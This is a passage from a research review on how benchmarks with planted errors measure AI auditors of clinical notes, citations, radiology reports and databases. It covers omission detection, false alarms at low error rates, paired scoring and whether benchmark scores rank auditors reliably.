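Omissions are the clearest example of an error that gives an auditor little to check. The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, yet many planted sets contain few of them.

To plant an omission in a note, the tester must know that the note contained the fact and be sure that it no longer does. Fox and colleagues started with the transcript of a consultation. A language model listed the facts that a complete note should record, each with a supporting quotation, and other models checked the list. To test this step, the researchers ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed.

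The researchers then corrected the clinician's note against the list to make the clean twin. A model mapped every place where the note stated each fact, and found 32% of the facts in more than one place. A diagnosis, for instance, may appear in the patient's history and again in the plan. For a complete omission, the researchers deleted every mention of a fact. For a partial omission, they deleted only the main statement, which left a fragment or a full restatement elsewhere.

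A panel of language models from two companies checked the edits. It rejected 55 of the complete omissions (44%), some for more than one reason. Of these, 29 left some trace of the fact and 28 no longer read naturally. The deletion removed other facts in 18 cases, and in 15 it removed text that did not state the target fact. Some of these failures occurred because the target combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history. The panel accepted a larger share of the partial omissions, 114 of 151.

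This filtering affects what the benchmark measures, because facts that appear once, in a sentence that can be removed cleanly, are more likely to survive the checks than facts spread through a note. The finished set has 500 pairs from 117 consultations, with 298 omissions and 202 commissions. It also includes partial omissions and some omissions from an earlier version of the benchmark, so it covers more than clean deletions.

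One of the researchers, a physician who had designed the methods, checked samples from several stages in about an hour. The physician graded the importance of 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching 14 exactly and coming within one grade on the other six. The physician also approved all eight corrected notes in the sample and agreed with all six of the panel's rejections, but could see those verdicts while checking. Samples this small can rule out only gross failure. A clinician from outside the team later tested the grading guide on 12 findings from a related study and matched 9 of the grades. No independent clinician has confirmed that the missing facts belong in the notes, which Fox and colleagues call the main open question about the omissions.

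The eight auditor designs tested on these pairs differed in the question put to the model, the form of its answer and whether it answered once or eight times. All eight scored far lower on omissions (0.50 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.50) than on commissions (0.79 to 0.94).

The lowest omission scores need careful interpretation because four of the designs had the model check only whether the transcript supported what the note said. A note can leave out an allergy and still pass that test, so a score near 0.50 is expected. The other four designs also had the model check whether anything important was missing, and it scored between 0.54 and 0.63. These scores, though still poor, are the fairer measure of how well the model detects omissions.

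The best design correctly ordered 69% of pairs when the fact was completely omitted, 61% when a fragment of it remained, and 53% when a restatement remained, counting ties as half. It did somewhat better on critical facts than on minor ones. Two of the designs, run on a Gemini model, scored 0.95 and 0.96 for commissions and 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions, so the gap between commissions and omissions is not limited to one company's models.

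All the commissions came from the earlier version, while most of the omissions were new, and this difference might have contributed to the gap. Leaving out the older omissions slightly widened the gap for the best design, from 0.305 to 0.329.

The model can check a wrong dose in the note against the transcript, but a missing dose leaves nothing in the note to check. To find the omission, the model would have to identify the important facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did about as well on omissions as on other errors, so the difficulty may be specific to how language models read.

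Fox and colleagues connect their result to AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine that gave models an original document and an edited copy side by side. The models scored 86% to 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that combines precision and recall. For deletions, the scores fell by an average of 57%. AbsenceBench's explanation is that language models work by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains none. Scores recovered considerably when the researchers put a marker at each deletion. An auditor of real notes cannot do this, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing.

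### Listing the facts first

An auditor can look for gaps in a note by listing the facts in the transcript, then checking whether the note contains each one. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in stages. One model lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest by importance, and a third decides whether each fact is in the note. They also tested simpler versions with the same paired measure.

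| Method | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole note (best of the eight designs) | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| A checklist of about 25 items, answered one by one | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| About 62 listed facts, each checked against the note | 0.817 | 0.665 |
| Facts listed, graded and then checked by separate models | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| One prompt that asks the model to list and check the facts, with room to reason | 0.670 | 0.978 |

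The methods that score highest on omissions do poorly on commissions, because an invented statement in the note doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital using one of them would need a second auditor to look for false statements.

A further test on 131 omissions separated the effect of listing the facts from the effect of checking each one individually. A single question about the whole note gave a score of 0.570. Adding the list of facts to that prompt raised the score to 0.634, which is within the range of repeated runs of the best design without a list. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. The list seems to account for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

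Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. The eight designs had to answer without any reasoning. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason at length, its score on these omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670, and with the list as well it reached 0.699. Extra reasoning closes about half the gap to the fact-by-fact method, so the eight designs' low scores partly reflect having no chance to reason.

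These scores depend on comparing each note with its clean twin. Given one note at a time, the staged system flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones, under a rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact. The single prompt flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones. Both did much better than the eight designs, but they still missed most omissions, and the flagging thresholds did not carry over to notes by commercial scribes.

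The staged system has an advantage in this test because it follows much the same process the researchers used to build the benchmark. The researchers reply that the simple version with 62 facts did equally well with different prompts and a different model listing the facts. The physician also reviewed ten notes on which the staged system and the best of the eight designs disagreed. The physician didn't know which had given which verdict, and sided with the staged system every time. This addresses the concern that the system had merely learned one model's habits. Both methods still assume that a good note contains every important fact on a list, but some clinicians would leave a few of those facts out.

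Partial omissions, which remove a fact from one place but leave it stated elsewhere in the note, raise a similar doubt. The staged system's rule flagged none of the 57 notes with a surviving mention. Arguably this was right, because the fact is still there. Fox and colleagues count these omissions as errors partly because the surviving mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases, where a hurried reader might miss it. Whether such an omission makes the note faulty depends on how clinicians use the note, so some of the omissions in the benchmark that are hardest to find are also the most debatable as errors.

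### One error per document

Each flawed note in the benchmark by Fox and colleagues has one planted error, but real notes often contain several errors. The staged system flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each note by a commercial scribe, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note.

An auditor is more likely to flag a document that contains several errors. If it has a 25% chance of noticing each of three unrelated omissions, it has a 58% chance of noticing at least one. A test that plants one error in each document would therefore understate how often the auditor flags documents with several, even if it measured recall on each error correctly.

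An error can also be harder to find when the rest of the record agrees with it. If a scribe writes the wrong drug in the history, the plan and the letter to the patient, comparing the three won't reveal the mistake. Similarly, the tests and treatment in a real note agree with a mistaken diagnosis. Planting the wrong drug in all three places is more realistic than planting it in one, but it takes more work and creates more opportunities for artefacts.

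Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether a blatant error draws an auditor's attention away from a subtle one. Each altered paper had four errors of varying severity, and the severity of the other three made no measurable difference to whether an auditor found a given error. They could not tell whether the presence of other errors mattered, since that would require copies with one error each.

### Errors like the auditor's own

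A planted error may be easier to find than a natural one even if the two look identical. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this while trying to teach three small language models to correct their own mistakes, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles, writing out each step.

For each model and task, the researchers trained one version on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes. Each planted mistake was followed by a statement that the step was wrong, and then by the right step. The researchers based the mistakes on ones they had seen models make, such as carrying a digit wrongly. They had also tried asking language models to write the mistakes, but the results were often implausible, and the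 text often included a remark that a mistake was being made.

To see how closely the planted mistakes resembled natural ones, Wu and colleagues collected 100 wrong steps in multiplication from each model trained only on correct solutions. For each step, they generated 10,000 planted mistakes at the same point. Between 95% and 99% of the models' own mistakes exactly matched at least one of the planted ones.

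The training nevertheless improved accuracy only a little. It added less than five percentage points in multiplication, and in Sudoku it added about ten points for two of the models and nothing for the third. The researchers then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in a wrong step. In multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of the planted mistakes but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 still recognised 78% of the natural mistakes, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural mistake, it repeated the wrong step.

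A likely explanation is that the planted mistakes often fell on steps the model could do, so when it checked them, its own answer disagreed with the one on the page. A natural mistake falls on a step that a very similar model got wrong, and the model checking it may well make the same mistake. The 95% to 99% figure shows that the planted set could contain almost every natural mistake, but not that the planted mistakes fell mainly on the steps where these models tend to fail.

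A planted set can therefore match natural errors in type, or even in exact wording, and still not be equally hard. But the size of the gap here is a poor guide to what an AI auditor would show. These models had been trained on planted mistakes, which would have raised their scores on those mistakes and widened the gap. They were also very small by current standards, and the tasks were arithmetic and puzzles. Most importantly, each model checked the output of a near copy of itself. An auditor built on a different model, or one that checks people's work, may not share the weaknesses that produced the errors.

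The result matters most when the same model writes and checks the records, for example when a clinic uses one system to draft its notes and audit them. A tester can collect the drafting model's own mistakes and give them to two auditors, one built on the same model and one on a different model. If the same-model auditor does worse than the other on these mistakes but not on planted ones, the likely reason is that it shares the drafting model's weaknesses.

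## False alarms, alarm thresholds and rare errors

An auditor's recall on planted errors is little guide to its usefulness without its false-alarm rate, even if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. One method from Fox and colleagues checks clinical notes against about 62 listed facts and flags any note that does not fully cover them all. It flagged 99.0% of the notes with a planted omission, but also 98.7% of the clean ones. A clinic using it would still have to reread nearly every note.

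### How rare errors lower precision

Someone who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. Let p be the share of records that are faulty, r the auditor's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The auditor correctly flags a share rp of all the records and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p), so

precision = rp/(rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an auditor flags 90% of faulty records (r = 0.9) and 10% of clean ones (f = 0.1). In a benchmark of 1,000 records, half of them faulty, it flags 450 faulty records and 50 clean ones, so its precision is 90%. Many benchmarks have about this share of faulty records because they pair each one with a clean twin. If only 2% of a firm's 1,000 records are faulty, the same auditor flags 18 of the 20 faulty records and 98 of the 980 clean ones. Its precision is 18 in 116, or about 16%. Judging a flag without considering how rare errors are is the base-rate fallacy,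 which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

When errors are this rare, better recall hardly improves precision. Perfect recall would raise it from 16% to 17% in this example, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The formula also gives the number of correct flags for each false alarm, which is (r/f) × p/(1 − p). So if two auditors check the same records, the one with the higher ratio of recall to false-alarm rate has the higher precision, however common the errors are.

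Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested systems that check reference lists for invented or garbled citations. Faulty citations, most of them planted, made up 54% of the main test set. The researchers consider 2% a realistic share for conference submissions. The last two columns below apply the formula to the recall and false-alarm rates they measured.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision with 54% faulty | Precision with 2% faulty |
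|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the same recall, so a test that measured only recall would rate them equal. If 2% of citations were faulty, about 1 in 9 of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be correct, compared with about 1 in 39 of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision but misses more than half the faulty citations. A conference that cares more about catching faulty citations than about avoiding extra checking might still prefer Claude Opus 4.7.

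Giving a checker more evidence can increase false alarms. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 search three databases of publications, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate rose too, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a citation if even one database had no record of it, although each database lacks many real papers. Similarly, the automatic checker used by ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, flagged real papers, including one whose foreign title the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed every paper with flagged references.

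### Precision on ordinary radiology reports

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, measured precision without planting errors. OpenAI's o3 looked for errors in 1,000 hospital reports that the source database did not list as erroneous, and physicians and radiologists checked every flag. With a single prompt, o3 flagged 191 reports, of which 12 contained a real error, a precision of 6.3%.

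The researchers then split the work into stages. A cheaper model removed headers and other material around the findings, o3 listed possible errors, and a second o3 prompt checked each one against the whole report. This system flagged 88 reports, of which 14 contained a real error, so precision rose to 15.9% without any loss of correct flags. In one false alarm that the second check removed, o3 had flagged "no masses" in the pelvis as contradicting metastases in the pelvic bones, although "no masses" referred only to the soft tissue.

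Five in six flags from the improved system were still false alarms. Kim and colleagues warn that radiologists who receive many false alarms start to ignore real alarms too, which would lower the combined recall of the auditor and radiologist. The study could not measure the auditor's own recall because nobody read the unflagged reports.

Precision can be high even when errors are rare. Qwen3 reached 90% precision on the reports that Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied, 4.6% of which contained an error. This implies a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5%. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same where only 1.4% of reports were faulty, as Kim and colleagues found, its precision would still be about 72%. The two studies used different models, languages and report templates, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the difference in precision.

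### Credit only for getting both notes right

Clean twins can show when an auditor flags too much. In paired scoring, the auditor reads each note separately and gets credit for a pair only if it flags the faulty note and clears the clean twin. Fox and colleagues compared their auditors using a less strict measure, which required only that the faulty note get the lower score.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, applied paired scoring to 15 open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. They used 680 pairs of clinical notes from four sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Tossing a coin for each note would get both notes right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, averaged 28.0%.

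Many of the same models looked adequate on F1, a common measure that combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). When half the notes are faulty, an auditor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 even though it gets no pair right. In 32 of the 60 combinations of model and dataset, F1 was at least 0.6 while the model got fewer than 25% of pairs right. On the notes from *MEDEC*, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest paired scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

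However, a model can fall below the 25% line even if it can partly tell the two notes in a pair apart. The notes are nearly identical, so a model tends to give both the same verdict, which lowers its paired score. A fairer test compares how many pairs the model gets right with how many it gets backwards, clearing the faulty note and flagging the clean one. A model that could not tell the notes apart would do each equally often. Zhang and Beheshti do not list the backwards pairs for each model, but they can be estimated. A pair in which the model flags both notes adds equally to recall and to the false-alarm rate, so recall minus the false-alarm rate equals the share of pairs it gets right minus the share it gets backwards.

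| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Clean notes flagged | Pairs right | Pairs backwards (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 79.0% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% | 3% |

By this test, Qwen 3-32B and UltraMedical 70B could usefully tell the notes apart, even though they scored close to chance. Gemma 3-4B had the highest recall of all 15 models but could barely tell them apart. All four models have false-alarm rates too high for a hospital to accept.

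The share of notes the models flagged also varied for reasons unrelated to the number of errors. UltraMedical 70B flagged 59% of the notes in one English set and 20% in the Chinese set, although half the notes in each set contained errors. On the same English set, Llama 3.1-70B got between 9% and 45% of pairs right, depending on the prompt and how the researchers sampled its answers.

When models flagged both the faulty and the correct version of a note from *MEDEC*, they quoted the erroneous sentence in the faulty version about 70% of the time, on average. A benchmark that gave credit for locating the error would have counted these as finds, even though the models had also flagged the correct version.

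These models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and the tests covered only errors that replace one statement with another. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on the *MEDEC* notes, where it got 42.3% of pairs right and the best open-weight model got 24.3%. The results for the 15 models are therefore a poor guide to how newer ones would score, but they do show that a model can get a respectable F1 by flagging nearly everything.

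### Benchmark thresholds on real scribe notes

Many auditors give each document a score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Testers usually set the threshold on their benchmark, where they know which documents are clean. Fox and colleagues tested whether such thresholds still worked on notes written by three commercial AI scribes.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit of 565 scribe notes from which these notes came. A language model searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and a panel of language models then tried to refute each one. For the threshold test, the researchers took all 87 notes in which the panel had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had confirmed no error of any kind. They ran three auditors on these 261 notes without adjusting anything.

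| Auditor | Benchmark notes with an omission flagged | Clean benchmark notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Cleared real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Staged system that checks each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| One prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The single prompt scores each note out of 10, and its rule was to flag any note below 10. This worked on the benchmark because 90% to 94% of the clean notes scored 10. Only 55.8% of the cleared real notes did, so the same rule flagged the other 44.2%.

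The benchmark's clean notes were unusually complete because the researchers had corrected them against lists of facts. Ordinary scribe notes have more gaps, and a gap can trigger an alarm even if the panel didn't think it serious enough to confirm.

This also explains much of the rise in detection, which is less impressive than it looks. The 87 notes had 284 confirmed findings, including repeats and errors other than omissions. When the single prompt gave a note less than full marks, any of that note's findings might have been the reason. The staged system specifies the missing fact, so the researchers could compare its flags with the panel's findings. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes (51.7%), but only 34 (39%) had a flag that seemed to match the confirmed omission, judging by shared words.

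Resetting the threshold reduced false alarms. When the single prompt flagged only notes that scored below 8, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. In the full collection, 87 notes had a confirmed omission and 388 had no confirmed error. With that mix, the change would raise precision from about 30% to 58% but lose more than half the detections. The results for the new threshold may be somewhat optimistic, because Fox and colleagues chose it on the same notes they used to measure it. A single threshold also may not suit every scribe, since the false-alarm rate under the original rule ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products.

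### Why the real false-alarm rates are upper bounds

The 174 cleared notes may still contain errors. The search produced 5,898 proposed errors rated important enough to check. The panel, which was told to refute each one if it defensibly could, confirmed 618. When the researchers rechecked a fifth of the notes under a lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes had at least one confirmed error. In a blind review of nine of the more important proposed errors that the panel had rejected, a physician judged all nine to be genuine. The search may also have missed some errors.

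A flag on a cleared note can therefore be correct. Let u be the share of cleared notes that really contain an error, h the share of those that the auditor flags, and f its true false-alarm rate. The measured rate is then

m = (1 − u)f + uh.

If the auditor flags faulty notes more often than clean ones (h > f), the measured rate m is higher than the true rate f. For example, if 30% of the cleared notes contain an error and the single prompt flags 85% of those, its measured rate of 44.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 27%. Nobody knows the real values of u and h, so Fox and colleagues report the measured rates only as upper limits.

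The same uncertainty affects p in the precision formula. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. To estimate precision, a hospital must first decide which gaps it wants an auditor to report.

### What users objected to

Some evidence on false alarms comes from people who chose to use an auditor. Nguyen and colleagues took the system that did best on their planted errors, OpenAIReview running on Claude Opus 4.6, and put it on a public website. It produced 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers, averaging about 20 comments each. Users gave individual comments 407 likes and 283 dislikes, or 1.44 likes per dislike.

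An LLM judge sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Likely reason for the dislike | Share of disliked comments |
|---|---|
| The comment reported a problem that did not exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the user dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The problem was trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
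| The system had misread the file | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

False alarms and nitpicks account for 56% of the dislikes. A benchmark that measures only recall would have missed both complaints and would have rewarded the system for commenting more. But the votes can't be used to measure precision, because users voted on only 2.5% of the 27,587 comments, may have voted mainly on those that pleased or annoyed them, and may have liked some that were wrong.

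Users could also mark a comment as resolved, but some probably did so to dismiss the comment rather than to show they had acted on it. Users resolved 41% of the comments they disliked and only 24% of those they liked.

### When clean twins do measure false alarms

Defenders of planted errors can reply that the clean twin exists to measure false alarms. An auditor that rejects correct work will flag the twin, as the language models in *RTLReviewBench* did with about a fifth of the correct chip designs. An auditor that invents findings, like the one that reported a "telepathic squirrel" to Parekh and colleagues, will flag it too. Precision can then be calculated from recall, the rate of flags on clean twins, and a separate estimate of p.

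The reply holds when the clean twins resemble the correct records that the auditor will check in practice. A script that fills in a firm's own invoice template can probably produce such twins. Corrected clinical notes did not resemble a scribe's ordinary output closely enough. The age of a record can also matter. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine citations in the main set, nearly all of them to papers from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 76% of genuine citations to papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented.

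The auditor must also run with the same prompt and threshold in the test as in real use. Rewording the prompt changed the citation checkers' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking.

A benchmark also needs enough clean twins. The staged system flagged 3 of the 112 clean notes in the benchmark, a rate of 2.7%, but with so few notes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 7.6%. If 2% of notes had an omission and the system caught 24.6% of those omissions, its precision could be from 6% to 36%. Even if an auditor flags none of its clean twins, a tester needs about 300 of them to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

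A firm can often get closer to the auditor's real false-alarm rate by running it on a few hundred of the firm's own recent records and having someone check every flag. If errors are rare, nearly all of those records are correct, so the share that the auditor wrongly flags is close to its false-alarm rate. This doesn't require a full answer key, because nobody has to find the errors that the auditor missed.

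## Whether planted-error scores can rank auditors or predict performance on real records

A firm choosing between two auditors may only need to know which one is better. Planted-error scores that are too high may still rank the auditors correctly, provided that planting raises every auditor's score by about the same proportion. Suppose one auditor finds 80% of planted errors and another finds 70%, and each finds natural errors at only 60% of its planted-error rate. They then find 48% and 42% of natural errors, so the firm picks the right one. But if the first finds natural errors at 50% of its planted-error rate and the second at 70%, they find 40% and 49%, and the firm picks the wrong one.

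### Database faults, planted and natural

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) made this comparison for AI agents that trace faults in company databases. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the expected $127 million, because a table several steps earlier supplied the previous day's exchange rates. Unlike most auditors, the agent is told at the start that something is wrong. It begins with the incorrect figure, inspects tables, code and logs, and has to name the object that caused the error.

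The planted faults include duplicated records, missing values and renamed columns. The natural faults are faulty queries from real users, which the researchers placed in otherwise sound databases they had built. For example, one user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. The researchers ran two comparisons, each with three models.

| Model | Planted faults traced | Natural faults traced |
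|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% of 86 runs | 70% of 20 runs |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% of 86 | 45% of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% of 86 | 10% of 20 |
| *Second comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% of 128 | 97% of 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% of 128 | 5% of 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% of 128 | 0% of 40 |

The order of the models was the same for planted and natural faults in both comparisons, although the faults themselves were very different. To measure how different, the researchers used total-variation distance. If type k makes up a share a of one set and b of the other, the distance is

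d = ½ × (the sum of |a − b| over all types).

The distance ranges from 0, for two sets with the same mix of error types, to 1, for two sets with no type in common. If a benchmark's errors are 80% arithmetic slips and 20% omissions, and a workplace's are 30% arithmetic slips and 70% omissions, the distance between them is 0.5. In the first comparison, the distance between the planted and natural faults was 1.0.

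This is encouraging for the fallback claim, but Kwok and colleagues warn that it does not establish "a general ranking guarantee". Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even an irrelevant test would match their ranking on natural faults one time in six. Most people could also have guessed without a benchmark that GPT-5 would beat its smaller version and an older small model. In the second comparison, DeepSeek traced two natural faults and Gemini none, a gap that chance alone would produce about half the time.

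The planted scores also poorly predicted the size of the gaps between models. GPT-5.6 Sol led DeepSeek by 27 points on planted faults and by 92 on natural ones. The task design may partly explain this. For a natural fault, an agent could learn what the query should do only from the user's request, whereas it could trace a planted fault from other evidence. The strongest models did better on the natural faults, so planted scores do not always overstate performance on natural ones.

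Models with similar scores are harder to rank. In the full planted-fault test of seven commercial models, Kimi K3 traced the fault in 82 of 128 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 81. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the 13 databases and projects behind the tasks, because tasks from the same database tend to be easy or hard together. They concluded that the test can separate bands of ability but not models ranked next to each other.

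The order also varied with the type of fault. GLM-5.2 came fourth overall but tied for first on missing uniqueness rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash came last overall but scored highest on renamed columns, with 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol led or tied for the lead on five of the six types, so its first place depended little on the mix of fault types. These scores by type also required the agent to inspect enough of the evidence.

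A test can also be too hard to rank the systems it tests. On a separate set of 43 tasks, most of them in large data pipelines taken from real projects, GPT-5 mini traced four faults, GPT-5 three and GPT-4o mini two. GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5 is a single task. The fuzzers that found none of 50 natural software bugs are an extreme case, since they all tied at zero and left no ranking for their planted-bug scores to predict.

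### The order of review systems on withdrawn papers

The results for research papers are mixed. In *Beyond Imitation*, the researchers' own system came first on both planted contradictions and withdrawn papers. The other three systems scored almost the same on the planted contradictions, so a journal could not use that test to choose among them. Their scores differed on the withdrawn papers, where LLM-Review came last under both matching rules.

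Natural errors did not settle the order either, because second place depended on whether the lenient or the strict rule was used. AgentReview succeeded on 39 of the 211 papers and AI Reviewer on 29 under the lenient rule, but AI Reviewer succeeded on 19 and AgentReview on 12 under the strict rule.

In both studies, tests with planted errors identified the best system when it was well ahead. There is less evidence that they can separate close competitors, which a buyer is more likely to need. Planted errors that closely resemble real ones, like TableEG's, may work better, but systems can still rank differently on planted and real errors even when their average scores are similar.

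### Different errors for different systems

Even a ranking that covers only planted errors can be wrong if each system is tested on a different set of them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research system of the same name that keeps detailed records of its work. To test whether the records make its claims easier to audit, they took 50 claims from one of its reports and falsified 25, for example by inflating a result or deleting a stated limitation. They did this five times with different selections of claims, then repeated the process with claims from two other research systems. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol checked each system's claims against that system's records. It reached an F1 of 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and scored lower with the other systems' records.

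The same auditor was used each time, but the errors differed because the three systems had made different claims. If some errors were harder to find than others, that could look like a difference in the quality of the records. Error difficulty can also distort comparisons between auditors when two companies each test their own auditor on their own planted errors. Suppose both auditors find 90% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones. One company plants 20 easy errors and 5 hard ones, so its auditor should find about 82%. The other plants 10 easy errors and 15 hard ones, so its auditor should find about 66%, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the choice of errors.

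Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each falsified claim without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent still led when the researchers compared errors with similar ratings. This is reassuring only if the ratings reflect how difficult the errors are for the auditor, and severity grades in other benchmarks have been at best a rough guide to that.

The researchers also ran the auditor on the reports without any records. Its F1 fell to 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for a system called Kosmos and 0.32 for a general coding agent. The coding agent's false claims were at least as easy to spot without the records as DiscoveryAgent's, so more obvious falsehoods probably do not explain DiscoveryAgent's lead over the coding agent. They might explain a little of its lead over Kosmos.

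Giving everyone the same errors ensures that differences in error difficulty can't explain differences in scores, and the researchers did this in a study with people. Eight machine learning researchers had an hour to review the same AI-written paper, which contained 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and its code but could not use AI tools, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had an AI auditor with access to the full records, and they found an average of 3.5. The result is preliminary because each group had only four people, and even the better group found only about one error in ten.

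Testing two auditors on the same errors also shows which errors only one of them found. In Litvak's benchmark, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors and GPT-5.4 found 60. Suppose GPT-5.5 found 21 that GPT-5.4 missed, and GPT-5.4 found 10 that GPT-5.5 missed. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Even an 11-point gap on 100 errors can leave some doubt about which model is better, and Litvak advises readers not to interpret gaps of a few errors.

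### Correcting for the mix of errors

To predict recall on their own records, a buyer can weight the auditor's recall on each type, r, by that type's share of the errors in those records, w:

R = the sum of w × r over all types.

Suppose auditor A finds 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of omissions. On a benchmark where 80% of the errors are slips and the rest are omissions, its recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. In a workplace where 30% are slips, its recall is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. The table adds auditor B, which is worse at finding slips but better at finding omissions.

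| | Slips found | Omissions found | Benchmark, 80% slips | Workplace, 30% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| Auditor B | 70% | 50% | 66% | 56% |

Auditor A outperforms auditor B on the benchmark but does worse in the workplace. Their ranking changes when slips make up half of the errors. If one auditor were at least as good as the other on every type of error, changing the mix of errors could not reverse their ranking, so a buyer should look at the scores for each type before trusting an overall ranking.

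The calculation assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to find. This assumption can fail even when planted errors closely imitate natural ones. The small language models, for example, recognised planted multiplication mistakes much more often than their own. If auditor A finds 20% of natural omissions rather than 30%, its recall in the workplace falls from 48% to 41%. Dividing errors into narrower types makes the assumption more plausible, but leaves fewer planted errors of each type to measure.

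Reweighting also makes the result less precise. If the benchmark has 80 slips and 20 omissions, the 95% confidence interval around auditor A's score of 78% is about ±7 points. The interval around the predicted 48% is about ±14 points, because that prediction depends mostly on how A did on only 20 omissions. Planting 50 of each error type would narrow the second interval to about ±9 points.

Reweighting cannot estimate how well an auditor finds error types that the benchmark lacks. If those types make up 20% of real errors and auditor A would find 48% of the rest, its overall recall could be anywhere from 38% to 58%. In *DataTrace*, the planted and natural faults had no types in common, so reweighting could not have ruled out any score from 0% to 100%. Scores on natural faults in the second comparison ranged from 0% to 97%.

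### Estimating how common each type is

A buyer rarely knows the real shares, since measuring them would take a complete answer key for a sample of records. Litvak suggests estimating them from what AI reviewers find. A researcher would run the best reviewer, or several together, on real papers and sort the errors it finds by type. The researcher would then scale up each count according to how often the reviewer catches planted errors of that type. If it catches only 10% of one type, the true number is presumably ten times the number it found. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false-negative rate, but this example uses the inverse of the detection rate, which is what the method needs.)

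Suppose some papers contain 30 slips and 70 omissions, and auditor A finds 27 of the slips and 21 of the omissions. Judging only by what it found, slips would seem more common. Dividing each count by the auditor's recall on planted errors of that type gives the true totals, 27/0.9 = 30 slips and 21/0.3 = 70 omissions. This is the seeding formula from the 1970s, applied to each error type separately.

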